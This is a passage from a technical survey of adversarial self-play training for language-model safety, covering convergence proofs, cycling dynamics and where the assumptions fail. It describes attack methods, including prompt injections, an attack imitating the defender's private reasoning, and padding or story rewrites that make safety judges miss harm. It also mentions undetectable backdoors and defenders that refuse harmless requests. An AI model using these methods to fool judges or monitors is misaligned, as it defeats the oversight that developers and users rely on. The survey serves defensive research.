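Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove a rate of convergence to equilibrium in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*. They measure convergence by the Nash gap, which, like exploitability, is the sum of what each player could gain by changing its policy, and is zero at an equilibrium. After T rounds, the gap for the players' average policies is at most of order 1/√T, so reducing this bound by a factor of ten takes 100 times as many rounds. Like Freund and Schapire, they derive convergence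 from the players' low regret.

The theorem applies to a modified algorithm that starts from uniform policies, solves every optimisation step exactly and returns the average of all the policies. The practical algorithm starts from a fine-tuned defender, takes approximate steps and returns the final models.

Zheng and colleagues also point out that an attacker without a diversity bonus converges to a single prompt, as happens in the Weapon example, where the defender then has no incentive to prepare for any other. A bonus spreads the attacks out, but it also changes the attacker's objective. Suppose refusals have a reward of 0 and one prompt's bonus is 0.3 below the average for the attacker's usual prompts. At an exact equilibrium, the expected reward on that prompt can be as low as −0.3, because an attacker that switched to it would lose as much in bonus as it gained in harm.

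### Refusing everything and training without an attacker

A defender that always refuses satisfies the safety conclusion of all these theorems. In Liu and colleagues' idealised game, it can also be part of an equilibrium. If the attacker always sends Weapon and the defender refuses every prompt, neither can gain by changing strategy. Theorem 1 therefore doesn't guarantee that the model is useful.

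The rewards used in training do better because they include harmless prompts. If the defender always refused, Self-RedTeam's attacker would do best with harmless prompts, on which refusals score only a − b. The defender could then gain 2b by answering, so always refusing is not part of an equilibrium. But the reward penalises refusal, not unhelpfulness, so a harmless but useless reply gets the full a + b if the judge doesn't count it as a refusal. Liu and colleagues sometimes add ordinary fine-tuning to make up for this.

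A more fundamental objection is that a defender that is optimal on every prompt doesn't need an attacker. Wen and colleagues' proof uses only the defender's half of their definition. In AdvGame's tabular setting, the defender's optimum is the same whatever the attacker sends. In Zheng and colleagues' idealised algorithm, the attacker's choices never affect what the defender learns, because in every round the defender multiplies the probability of each response by e<sup>r/β</sup> and then rescales. A developer who could adjust the response to every prompt separately could replace the attacker with a list of all the prompts.

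Liu and colleagues argue that holding either player fixed breaks the dynamics needed to reach an equilibrium and removes the guarantee. That is true of the training method they propose, but a defender that meets Wen and colleagues' condition is safe however the developer trained it.

There are far too many prompts to train the defender on each one, and the same weights determine its responses to all of them. It learns from a small sample and has to generalise to the rest, so the choice of sample matters. An attacker concentrates the sample on prompts where the current defender fails.

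Paulus and colleagues offer some support for this. When their attacker learned only the required output format and not how to attack, attacks on the defender succeeded 16.6% of the time on the WildJailbreak benchmark, compared with 8.5% when the attacker trained fully. On HarmBench the rates were much closer, at 5.1% and 4.7%.

None of the theorems proves that an attacker's coverage is good enough. Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker would switch to any prompt that works, which amounts to assuming a perfect search. If a trained attacker can find only the prompts in some set S, their argument limits unsafe responses only for prompts in S. The defender could fail on every prompt outside S and the two players would still be at an equilibrium. A guarantee for those prompts would also require showing how safe behaviour on S generalises to them.

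## Whether training reaches the equilibrium

The safety theorems for Self-RedTeam, MAGIC and AdvGame help only if training gets close to the equilibrium they describe. Low regret makes the average of the strategies over training approach the equilibrium (average-iterate convergence), but a developer who releases the final model needs the strategies at the final step to approach it (last-iterate convergence).

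### A game in which gradient steps spiral outwards

Suppose the defender chooses a number x, the attacker chooses a number y, and the defender's loss is xy. The only equilibrium of this zero-sum game is x = y = 0. In each step, both players move a little in the direction that helps them. With step size η, the step is

x → x − ηy and y → y + ηx

Each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium, x² + y², by exactly 1 + η². With η = 0.1, the distance grows by a factor of about 1.005 per step and about 145 over 1,000 steps.

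A smaller step size slows the outward spiral but doesn't reverse it. With η = 0.032, players who start at a distance of 1 from the equilibrium are about 1.65 away after 1,000 steps. Their average positions are much closer to it. The total change in the defender's number, x, is −η times the sum of the attacker's numbers, y. The average y is therefore equal in size to the total change in x divided by 1,000η, which is at most about 0.08. The same limit applies to the average x.

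If the players alternate single steps, with the attacker responding to the defender's new x, they stay on a closed curve around the equilibrium. If each side instead takes K steps while the other is frozen, each turn is equivalent to one step of size Kη, and the path stays bounded only if Kη is below 2. With η = 0.1, that means fewer than 20 steps a turn. At 25 steps a turn, each full round eventually multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by 4. Probabilities can't grow without limit, so players choosing between Strict and Lenient would swing from one extreme to the other.

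### Why low regret doesn't rule out cycles

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* that a large family of learning rules cycles in this way. The family, called "follow the regularised leader", includes Hedge and some forms of gradient descent. At each moment, a player uses the strategy that maximises its total past payoff minus a penalty that usually keeps the strategy spread over several options.

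In a continuous-time version of training, average regret shrinks as 1/t, faster than the usual 1/√t. But if the equilibrium of a zero-sum game gives every option some probability, almost every path keeps returning arbitrarily close to its starting point instead of settling at the equilibrium.

The proof describes each player by the running differences between the total payoffs of its options, and it relies on two facts about how these differences change:

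- The motion preserves volume, so a cloud of nearby starting points can never shrink to a single point.
- One quantity stays constant along every path. For Hedge, it is the KL divergence from the equilibrium strategy to the current strategy, added up over the two players, plus a constant.

In the Strict and Lenient game, the defender plays Strict 60% of the time at equilibrium, and the attacker plays Disguise 30% of the time. If both players start at 50%, the total divergence stays at 0.102, and the defender's share of Strict swings between about 38% and 80% forever. A developer who stops training when that share is lowest releases a mixture that loses 0.54 to Disguise, and one who stops when it is highest releases a mixture that loses 0.44 to Bait. Both losses exceed the value of the game, which is 0.38.

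Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that the cycling persists when the players use different penalties. It also persists when more than two players are linked by zero-sum games, so training one defender against several attackers would not remove it. According to their analysis, these dynamics can converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and neither player randomises in it. Adding a version of the defender that lost 0.05 to Disguise and 0.06 to Bait would create such an equilibrium, because the defender would always use that version and the attacker would always respond with Bait.

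### How a KL penalty can stop the cycling

In the xy game, suppose each player also pays a penalty of α/2 times the square of its own number. With α = 0.1 and step size η = 0.1, each simultaneous step multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by about 0.995, so 1,000 steps reduce it to about 1/145 of its starting value. A weaker penalty requires smaller steps. With α = 0.01, the same reduction takes about 100,000 steps even at the best step size.

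This penalty pulls both players towards zero, which happens to be the equilibrium. A KL penalty pulls them towards a reference model, which is normally not at the equilibrium. In the xy game, if the reference point is a distance of 1 from the original equilibrium and α = 0.1, the players converge to a point about 0.1 away from that equilibrium.

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues developed this idea into an algorithm called magnetic mirror descent in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022). Each update maximises the player's payoff minus two penalties, one for distance from the current strategy and one for distance from a fixed reference strategy, the "magnet". The players converge to a quantal response equilibrium, where each plays the KL-penalised best response to the other.

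Sokota and colleagues prove that in games with several moves and hidden information, the error shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each step (linear convergence). They also trained neural networks with the algorithm on Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, two board games with hidden moves, and report favourable results.

The table shows how the penalty moves the equilibrium of the Strict and Lenient game when the reference gives each option probability 1/2. The last column is the most an attacker without a penalty could inflict on the resulting defender.

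| β | Share of Strict | Share of Disguise | Worst-case loss |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 0.380 |
| 0.01 | 61% | 30% | 0.382 |
| 0.1 | 66% | 36% | 0.397 |
| 1 | 55% | 51% | 0.413 |

Even with the penalty, some training schedules don't converge. With β = 0.1 and a step size of 1, magnetic mirror descent reduces the distance to the equilibrium by about 7% a step once the players are near it. But if the two sides take turns training all the way to their penalised best responses while the other is frozen, the share of Strict eventually jumps between 6% and 99.9%. In this game, alternating best responses converge only if β is above about 0.24.

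Wen and colleagues say their alternating phases simulate best-response dynamics. Each phase has a limited number of updates, so their training lies between the two cases. Shorter phases should make cycling less likely, but their paper gives no phase length that would prevent it.

### Last-iterate results for language-model games

Most last-iterate theorems for language models concern preference games, in which two policies answer the same prompt and a judge picks the better answer. Munos and colleagues' Nash-MD, which Paulus and colleagues adapted for AdvGame, trains each new policy against a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference model. The mixture gives answer y a probability proportional to

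π<sub>t</sub>(y)<sup>α</sup> π<sub>ref</sub>(y)<sup>1−α</sup>

with α between 0 and 1. The reference model acts much like the magnet. According to Paulus and colleagues, Nash-MD's last iterate provably converges to the equilibrium for tabular policies.

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) proves linear last-iterate convergence in preference games with a KL penalty. An extragradient method takes a trial step, calculates the slopes there, and uses them to move from the original point. In the xy game with η = 0.1, each update multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by about 0.995. This works even without a penalty, so the equilibrium does not shift. The trial step roughly doubles the computation per update. The theorem again covers only tabular policies, and the paper leaves neural networks to future research.

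*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses the more realistic case of policies with parameters, such as a network's weights. It proves that plain self-play converges in the last iterate with high probability, but the analysis also suggests that its stability may be limited. A second algorithm adds a proximal-point method, which works through a series of easier problems, each with a penalty for moving far from the previous solution. The paper proves last-iterate convergence for this version too, and tests a practical form of it on language models.

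Both players in these games do the same job, but in red-teaming an attacker writes prompts and a defender answers them, so the theorems don't directly apply.

*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) takes a more general approach, reducing last-iterate convergence to average-iterate convergence. In a matrix game, such a reduction can have each player play the running average of its earlier strategies, so that its latest strategy is the average. Because payoffs are linear, a player can calculate the payoffs against the newest strategy in its opponent's average from the change in payoffs against that average. To play such an average, a language model would have to keep all its old checkpoints.

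### AdvGame's averaged models

In AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues keep an exponential moving average of the attacker's weights and another of the defender's. They use these averaged models to generate the training data and return them at the end. They give a decay rate of 0.95, which normally means that each update keeps 95% of the old average and adds 5% of the new weights. Their printed formula swaps these percentages, which would leave almost no averaging.

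On the usual reading, the average covers roughly the last 20 steps, while average-iterate theorems concern the average over the whole run. In the xy game with alternating steps of 0.1, this kind of average still circles the equilibrium, at a little under half the distance of the latest strategies.

Paulus and colleagues use the moving average in place of Nash-MD's geometric mixture because sampling from the mixture takes too much compute. Unlike the mixture, which always includes the reference model, the moving average only starts from it. After 100 steps, the reference model's share of the average is about 0.6%, so the loss function has to provide nearly all the pull towards the reference model.

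Using averaged models to generate the data can also add a delay. If each player in the xy game responds to a moving average of its opponent, it reacts to old positions, and each simultaneous step multiplies the players' distance from the equilibrium by about 1.03 instead of 1.005. In AdvGame, however, removing the averaging raised the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 8.5% to 49.5%. Paulus and colleagues suggest that averaging prevents the models from overfitting to recent changes. The lower attack success rate with averaging is evidence of a better defender, but it doesn't show that the players converged.

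Paulus and colleagues derive losses for estimating AdvGame's unique tabular equilibrium, but they don't prove that training reaches it. In the version based on Nash-MD, each player's equations contain the other player's equilibrium policy. That policy is unknown, so they substitute the current mixture as a best guess.

In the tabular case, a convergence proof should be fairly easy, because the defender could converge first, whatever the attacker does, and the attacker could then converge against that defender. This argument fails when weights are shared or prompts are ambiguous, because the defender's convergence then depends on what the attacker does.

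### Hardness results

No method is likely to find equilibria efficiently in every game. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2021), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, studied zero-sum games in which the loss can curve in any direction, as it does for neural networks. They proved that finding an approximate local min-max point, where neither player can gain much from a small change, is PPAD-complete. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem. The proof uses constraints that link the two players' choices, so it doesn't directly cover an attacker and a defender with independent weights.

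Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum matrix game is also PPAD-complete, even with two players, while linear programming solves zero-sum matrix games efficiently. AdvGame is general-sum, so it can't rely on that efficient method, although its tabular version avoids the difficulty.

These are worst-case results, and a particular game may be much easier. Wen and colleagues call their own equilibrium intractable because the number of possible outputs is huge, but they don't prove that it is intractable.

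### A linear classifier that keeps changing its mind

Convergence in adversarial training is best understood for image classifiers. The attacker changes each image slightly to make the classifier fail, and the developer trains the classifier on the altered images. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) found a simple case in which this process never converges (*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*).

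The classifier predicts a label y, either +1 or −1, from the sign of a weighted sum of features. Feature i has an average value of yμ<sub>i</sub>, and the features are independent once the label is known. The attacker can shift every feature by up to ε. If |μ<sub>i</sub>| is at most ε, the feature is non-robust, because the attacker can cancel or reverse its connection with the label. The classifier is trained to minimise the hinge loss plus a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. The hinge loss is zero when a prediction is correct by a large enough margin.

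The attacker's best response shifts every feature by ε against the sign of its weight. Take a non-robust feature with μ = 0.01 and ε = 0.02:

1. The classifier gives the feature a positive weight.
2. The attacker lowers the feature by 0.02 for label +1, so its average there becomes −0.01, and does the reverse for label −1.
3. The classifier retrains on the altered data, where the feature now points the other way, and gives it a negative weight.
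4. The attacker reverses its shift. The average for label +1 becomes 0.03, and the classifier returns to a positive weight.

Balcan and colleagues prove that a non-robust feature can't have a positive weight two rounds in a row, and the same holds for negative weights. This alone would still let the weights converge by shrinking to zero, so the rest of the proof shows that the classifier keeps relying on these features.

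Balcan and colleagues use data with one robust feature, which matches the label with probability p, and many weak non-robust features, which are much more informative when combined. Their synthetic experiment has 2,000 weak features, each with a mean and standard deviation of 0.01. The average of these features has a standard deviation of only about 0.0002, so it identifies the label almost perfectly, while the robust feature is right 70% of the time. After the attack, the weak features identify the label just as well, but in reverse. Balcan and colleagues prove that the weights never converge if there are enough weak features, the penalty λ is large enough, ε is more than twice each weak feature's mean, and the features' variances are bounded.

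The game has an equilibrium, and it is robust. The attacker shifts each non-robust feature by exactly its mean, so that the feature gives no information about the label, and shifts the robust features by the full ε. The classifier then gives the non-robust features zero weight. The attacker can't gain by shifting them any further, so neither player has a reason to change. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium has this same classifier.

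So the equilibrium attacker avoids attacking at full strength, because doing so would leave a pattern for the next classifier to learn. But an attacker that only maximises the current loss has no incentive to stop at the mean, since every shift gives the same loss once the weight is zero.

The developer can avoid the problem by taking the attacker's response into account while choosing the weights. For a linear classifier, the worst attack lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the developer can put this term into the loss and minimise the result. Balcan and colleagues call this optimal adversarial training and prove that it gives non-robust features zero weight.

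In the synthetic experiment, ordinary adversarial training reached 100% accuracy on unaltered data but 0% under attack. Optimal adversarial training reached 70% on both, which is what the robust feature allows. On images of handwritten zeros and ones, with ε = 64/255 and five gradient steps per round, ordinary training reached about 20% accuracy under attack after ten rounds, and optimal training reached about 80%.

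When the classifier took only one gradient step before each new attack, the two methods were about equally robust. One extra step lowered ordinary training's accuracy under attack by about 10 percentage points, and two extra steps lowered it by almost 20. This matches the xy game, where longer turns make a bounded orbit grow.

### Guarantees for very wide networks

Neural networks can do better than this linear example if they are wide enough. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, consider a network with H layers of width m. After each gradient step, they move the weights back into a small region around their starting values, whose size depends on a number R. Let L<sub>A</sub> be the training loss under whatever attack A the developer uses, and let L* be the lowest loss that any weights in the region can achieve against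 the strongest attack. After about R²H²/ε² steps, with high probability,

min<sub>t</sub> L<sub>A</sub>(W<sub>t</sub>) − L* ≤ ε

where W<sub>t</sub> is the network's weights at step t, and ε is now the permitted error.

The theorem assumes that the loss is smooth and convex in the network's output. It also assumes that m, the number of neurons in each layer, is at least of order R⁹H¹⁶/ε⁷ and at least of order d², where d is the number of inputs. Ignoring constants, for R = 1, ten layers (H = 10) and ε = 0.1, about 10,000 steps are enough, but the theorem requires 10<sup>23</sup> neurons in each layer.

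The proof needs a very wide network because such a network behaves almost linearly in its weights near the starting point. Gao and colleagues can then treat the attack as an opponent that picks a new loss function at every step, as in online learning. The result guarantees only that at least one checkpoint does well on the training data against the attack used in training, and a stronger attack might defeat that checkpoint. Like a regret bound, the result doesn't guarantee anything about the final step in particular.

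Two-layer networks can provably reach a low robust loss if they are wide enough, but the width used in the proof can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

### Approximate attacks

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, ask how good the attack has to be. They judge an altered image x by

c(x) = max<sub>x′</sub> ⟨x′ − x, ∇<sub>x</sub>f⟩

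where x′ ranges over the permitted images and ∇<sub>x</sub>f is the slope of the loss at x. This is the largest further gain that the slope predicts, so c(x) = 0 means that the attacker can't find an improvement by following it.

If c(x) is at most δ for every training image, then after T steps the average squared gradient of the robust loss is at most

4σ√(LΔ/T) + 2L<sub>θx</sub>²δ/μ

Here σ measures the noise in the gradients, Δ is how far the starting loss is above the minimum, and L and L<sub>θx</sub> measure how quickly the gradients can change. Longer training shrinks the first term but doesn't affect the second, which depends on the quality of the attack.

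The theorem requires the loss to be smooth and strongly concave in the image, with curvature of at least μ, so each image has only one worst alteration. Wang and colleagues say that the attacker's problem is typically non-concave, which makes the assumption hard to accept. Even if it holds, a small gradient means only that training has nearly stopped improving the model, whose loss could still be high.

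Their experiments also suggest that the strongest attack isn't always best for training. They started with weak attacks and made them stronger over time. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a large network trained this way had 48.7% accuracy under a 20-step attack, compared with 45.8% in the earlier result they used as a baseline.

### From images to prompts

Wang and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to text because it requires the gradient of the loss as the input changes gradually. A prompt can only change by whole tokens, and a single word can reverse its meaning. A developer could calculate gradients for the numbers that represent tokens inside the model, but most points near those numbers don't correspond to any text.

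Gao and colleagues' theorem is more promising in this respect. It allows the attack to be any function of the current weights, even a discontinuous one, so the attack could choose from a list of rewritten prompts. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning also depends on earlier versions of the defender, but the proof could probably be extended to cover this because it treats the attack as an opponent choosing the losses. The other assumptions are harder to satisfy. No real language model is nearly wide enough, and the expected reward for sampled text isn't a convex loss on the model's output.

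By contrast, the theorems for tabular games with a KL penalty apply to discrete prompts and do not require a wide network, but they need a separate set of probabilities for each prompt.

Training a language model could cycle as it did in the linear example. Surface features such as a fictional setting or a polite tone are non-robust, because an attacker can add or remove them at will. Suppose the attacker puts every harmful request inside a story. A defender that trains on these prompts for a long time may learn to refuse stories and comply with plain requests. The attacker then switches to plain harmful requests and harmless stories, and the defender has to reverse what it learned. No formula gives the worst prompt for a language model, so the developer can't use optimal adversarial training to prevent this cycle. Updating the attacker more often should help, as it did for the linear classifier,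 but no theorem establishes how often is enough.

Developers can look for cycling by saving every attacker and testing each new defender against all of them. If an old attacker does better against the latest defender than against the previous one, the latest defender has lost some protection. A defender that passes could still fail against an attack that no saved attacker has found.

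## Where the assumptions fail for language models

Even if training reaches the equilibrium, the safety theorems rely on four assumptions: that the attacker finds the best available attack, that the judge scores responses correctly, that outsiders attack in the same ways as the trained attacker, and that the defender can choose its response to each prompt independently. None of these holds exactly for a language model. Some of these failures only add a term to the bound, while others remove certain prompts from the guarantee. Policy regret bounds have a further weakness because an attacker that keeps its weights may never mix.

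### An attacker that misses the best attack

In the game behind Self-RedTeam's theorem, the defender's expected reward u(x) on any prompt x is at least −2ε at an ε-equilibrium. This assumes that the attacker searches perfectly. Let δ be a trained attacker's shortfall, the extra gain that the best possible attack offers beyond anything training can find. The bound becomes

u(x) ≥ −2ε − δ

If a safe response is worth no more than a refusal, up to a fraction 2ε + δ of the responses to a prompt can be unsafe. With ε = 0.01, this limit is 2% for a perfect attacker (δ = 0) and 32% for one with δ = 0.3.

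Training curves don't reveal δ. Suppose attack success falls from 60% to 5% during training. The defender may have become so good that even the best attack works only 6% of the time, or the attacker may have stopped improving before it found a prompt that works 80% of the time. The curve looks the same in both cases, but the shortfall in attack success is 1 percentage point in the first and 75 in the second.

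A comparison by Wallace and colleagues shows how this could happen. They gave GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 the same ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent. The two made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. A developer who tested with only GPT-5.5 would have seen a plateau and might have concluded that the agent was secure.

A low attack success rate can also be temporary. In the self-play experiments, attack success dipped each time the defender learned to resist a strategy, and the attacker then switched to another. Some of the strongest attacks appeared only late in training. One imitates the defender's private reasoning, so that the defender treats the attacker's instructions as its own conclusions.

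A developer can measure a lower bound on δ by freezing the defender and attacking it with a longer training run, a different starting model or human experts. If the new attacker succeeds 20% of the time and the old one succeeded 5% of the time, the old attacker's shortfall is at least 15 points. The search method matters as well as the model. Wallace and colleagues gave one frozen attacker the same number of queries either as independent attempts or as a sequence in which it could read each result and revise. Revising worked better, especially with many queries.

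Another check is to plant a weakness in the defender and see whether the attacker finds it. Neither check gives an upper bound on δ, because no efficient search can find some weaknesses. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a malicious trainer can plant such weaknesses, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

The theorem can still help a developer decide where to use compute. More rounds of training shrink the regret term but leave the attacker's shortfall, δ, unchanged unless the attacker also improves. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with roughly as much compute as it used for the reinforcement learning of its recent production models. That makes sense if δ is the largest term.

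### A judge that is usually right

Suppose the judge's score is within γ of the true reward for every prompt and response. A defender that scores at least −2ε − δ on every prompt then has a true expected reward of at least −2ε − δ − γ. A small judge error therefore weakens the guarantee only slightly.

Developers usually know only that the judge is right on most of a test set, which is a weaker condition. For example, there might be 10,000 equally common prompts, with one fixed response to each, and a judge that is wrong about a single response.

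- If the judge calls a safe response harmful, the attacker can send that prompt every time. Measured attack success is 100%, although the defender never fails.
- If the judge calls a harmful response safe, the attacker earns nothing from that prompt and has no reason to send it. Measured attack success can be zero, while an outsider who finds the prompt succeeds every time.

The judge's average error is 0.01% in both cases. Smoothness limits how much an attacker can concentrate its prompts on the judge's errors, so the judge is wrong on at most 0.0001/σ of those prompts. This bound is 1% when σ = 0.01, but it is 100% when σ = 0.0001, which is no limit.

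Missing harm is the judge's more dangerous error because neither player has an incentive to expose it. In the theorem's game, the defender may even have an incentive to cause it, since a detailed harmful answer that the judge rates as safe and helpful can score higher than a refusal. The reward that Self-RedTeam uses in training is better in this respect because a refusal already earns the maximum if the judge labels the prompt harmful.

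Optimisation can also move responses away from the data on which the judge was accurate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which covers reward models in general, gives the hypothetical example of a reward model whose training data always favour longer answers. Training against it would produce longer and longer answers, well past the point where length helps.

Errors that average out to zero can still do harm. In an example from *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), the true quality of responses follows a standard normal distribution. The judge scores responses exactly, except that it adds random noise with mean zero and standard deviation 2 when quality is between −1 and 1. The highest scores then come almost entirely from middling responses with large positive noise. As the score cut-off for selection rises, the average quality of the selected responses approaches 1. (The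 paper gives the limit as 0, but the calculation gives 1.) If the same noise applied to every response, average quality would keep rising with the cut-off.

### What judges get wrong under attack

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) looks mainly at false alarms. Its researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open-weight models and kept only responses that the StrongREJECT judge had scored as harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of these. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 (22%) were harmful, although its text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses.

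Four other judges did little better than chance on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. For responses from Llama 3.1 8B, one of them, JailJudge, had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack. (AUROC is the chance that a judge ranks a random harmful response above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The sample leaves out the plain refusals that StrongREJECT passed, so judges are probably much more accurate in ordinary use. But an attacker rewarded by a judge will search for the kind of response that the sample contains.

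A judge's false alarms can change which attack ranks best. Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 small variations of a request and keeps the response that the judge scores as most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate until the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are actually harmful. It then had the lowest.

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) measured how often judges missed harm in a set of 100 responses, half of them harmful. WildGuard, the main judge in Self-RedTeam's training, missed 2% of the original harmful responses and all of them after the researchers added a long harmless passage to the end. Llama Guard 3's miss rate rose from 4% to 28% when harmless text came both before and after the response. Rewriting the responses as stories raised the miss rate of HarmBench's judge from 12% to 36%,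 although human labels stayed the same. The researchers made these changes deliberately, so the results don't show that a defender would learn to make them during training.

Truncating answers before classifying them can also hide harm. Liu and colleagues sent only the first 512 tokens of each answer to the classifier in their safety evaluations, so anything harmful after that point would not count.

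Training Self-RedTeam with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, improved 8 of 11 safety measures over training with WildGuard, and the defender also improved on tests that used other judges or fixed labels. These results are good evidence that the gains don't come only from overfitting to WildGuard. They are weaker evidence against errors that judges share, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found types of request on which judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Averaging the judges' scores didn't solve the problem.

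### Measuring and limiting judge error

A developer can correct for false alarms by having people check a sample of the judge's alarms. If the judge flags 300 of 1,000 attacks and 22% of its alarms are real, the corrected count is 66. Collecting several flagged responses for each request also helps. At that precision, one alarm has a 22% chance of being a real failure, while ten independent alarms have a 92% chance of including at least one.

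Missed harm takes more work to measure because people have to check responses that the judge passed. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of these responses are harmful, they would have to check about 30,000 chosen at random and find no harm. Even that result would limit only the average error rate, and an outsider could still look for the harmful responses that the judge passes.

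Tasks whose outcome a program can check are a better choice. In some of GPT-Red's environments, the defender has to keep a PIN secret or put text into a fixed format. A simple check can be right in nearly every case for these tasks, so a limit on error for every prompt is realistic. No such check exists for whether a chemistry answer is dangerous. For jailbreaks, Wallace and colleagues use scoring rubrics. They also reject attacks that already contain the forbidden content and ask only for a translation or similar change, because the answer would give the user nothing new.

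Using more varied judges may also help. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that attackers trained on a single automatic detector tended to produce simpler attacks and exploit the detector more often. The researchers found no significant examples of this when they used a language-model judge with varied rubrics. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives two training methods that provably avoid the point where a higher score starts to mean worse behaviour, though its theory isn't specific to red-teaming.

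AISI's research agenda *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* separates mistakes in human labels from mistakes in how the reward model generalises, and calls for theory that covers both. It also suggests a contest in which one team builds a flawed reward model and another tries to detect the flaw. The agenda warns that if developers keep fixing the exploits they notice, the remaining ones may be harder to catch.

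### Outsiders with other kinds of attack

A theorem about a game covers only the attacks the game allows. This limit is separate from the shortfall δ, because even a perfect search of the allowed attacks gives no information about attacks outside that set.

| Training method | What the attacker can write | An attack outside that set |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | One prompt, within a 2,048-token limit | A conversation that escalates over several turns |
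| AdvGame | A natural-language rewrite of a seed | A string of meaningless characters |
| GPT-Red's prompt injections | One tool response or a set of unprivileged files | Instructions split across two tool responses |

Outsiders can also write in a language that rarely came up in training or use a tool that the developer added later. Someone who can edit the weights isn't restricted to prompts. Liu and colleagues tested a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with its safety training removed, and it responded safely to only 12% of the harmful prompts in one benchmark, compared with 97% for the original.

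Attacks that are rare in ordinary traffic barely affect a bound on average loss. If loss runs from 0 to 1 and 1% of ordinary traffic falls outside the trained set, that traffic adds at most 0.01 to the average. But an attacker who knows about the gap can send only inputs from outside the trained set, and the theorem then doesn't rule out failure on every one of them.

Defences do sometimes transfer. Wallace and colleagues kept whole data sets and all agentic coding tasks out of GPT-5.6's prompt-injection training, and the model still resisted more than half of the attacks on them. Self-RedTeam's relative improvement was smaller against a multi-turn attack than against PAIR, a single-turn attack, on all three models tested. These results measure generalisation, which the equilibrium theorems don't predict. Holding out a whole category of attack is still a good way to estimate how far a defence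 transfers, but it can test only categories that somebody has thought of. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not try.

A developer can also limit outside attackers to options closer to those the trained attacker had. For example, the product could reject prompts over 2,048 tokens, limit the number of turns or let the model read only one untrusted document at a time. Paulus and colleagues train only against natural-language attacks and suggest using separate classifiers to catch text to which a language model assigns very low probability. The limits make the product less useful, and the developer must also defend the classifiers against attack.

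The theorem also suggests giving the training attacker more power than outsiders will have, because a guarantee against a larger set of attacks covers every smaller set within it. GPT-Red often sees the probabilities the defender gave to each token and a full record of the defender's actions, which outsiders usually don't see.

### One set of weights for every prompt

AdvGame's tabular defender can improve its response to one prompt without changing any other, but a neural network uses the same weights for every prompt.

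Suppose a defender can recognise a story but can't tell whether it conceals a harmful request. If it refuses stories with probability p, it fails on harmless stories with probability p and on harmful ones with probability 1 − p. Its worst-case failure rate is therefore at least 50%, while a defender that could choose its response to each prompt separately could have a rate of zero.

This limitation affects the theorems differently. Self-RedTeam's original proof needs only a defender that can refuse everything, which a network can easily learn to do. The stronger result for its training reward needs a defender that refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones. That reward gives *a* points for avoiding harm and *b* for refusing or answering correctly, so the highest score is a + b. If the best available network can guarantee only a + b − c against every attack, the harmful share of responses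 to any prompt is at most

**(c + 2ε + δ)/(2a)**

With a = 1, ε = 0.01, δ = 0 and c = 0.2, the limit rises from 1% to 11%. Wen and colleagues' theorem requires an optimal response to every prompt, so it may apply to no network of the chosen size.

Fixing one failure can cause a much larger one elsewhere. Liu and colleagues tested a rival defence, LLM-LAT, which almost eliminated harmful responses. But it also cut the share of harmless prompts that the models answered, from 92.4% to 0.4% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 94.8% to 55.2% on Qwen2.5 7B.

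Using the same weights for the attacker and the defender creates another conflict. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model that can write harmful attacks with the right prompt is necessarily unsafe as a defender, so they train two separate models.

A developer can measure these side effects by rerunning all the harmful and harmless tests after every repair and counting the prompts that got worse. Estimating c is harder. The developer could train the network for a long time on a fixed, difficult set of both kinds of prompt, but any remaining failures might come from poor training rather than a limit on what the network can represent. A separate classifier for harmful requests would let the developer adjust refusals without retraining the main model, though the classifier's own weights also affect its output on many prompts.

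### Replacing a mixture with one model

In the Strict and Lenient game, the equilibrium mixture loses at most 0.38, but a developer who releases a single version can do no better than Strict, which can lose 0.5. A game between single networks may have no equilibrium.

Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2020), in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*, show that this problem is less serious than it looks. The payoff can depend on the networks' weights in a complicated way and still be linear in their behaviour. Their proof has three steps:

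1. An equilibrium exists if each player can use a mixture of networks.
2. A fairly small mixture comes close to that equilibrium.
3. A single larger network can reproduce the small mixture.

The argument suits language models because their responses are already sampled at random. A model that gives Strict's answer 60% of the time and Lenient's 40% of the time has the same expected loss on each prompt as a random draw between the two versions with those probabilities. So instead of keeping every checkpoint, the developer could train another model to imitate responses drawn from all of them, if that model is large enough.

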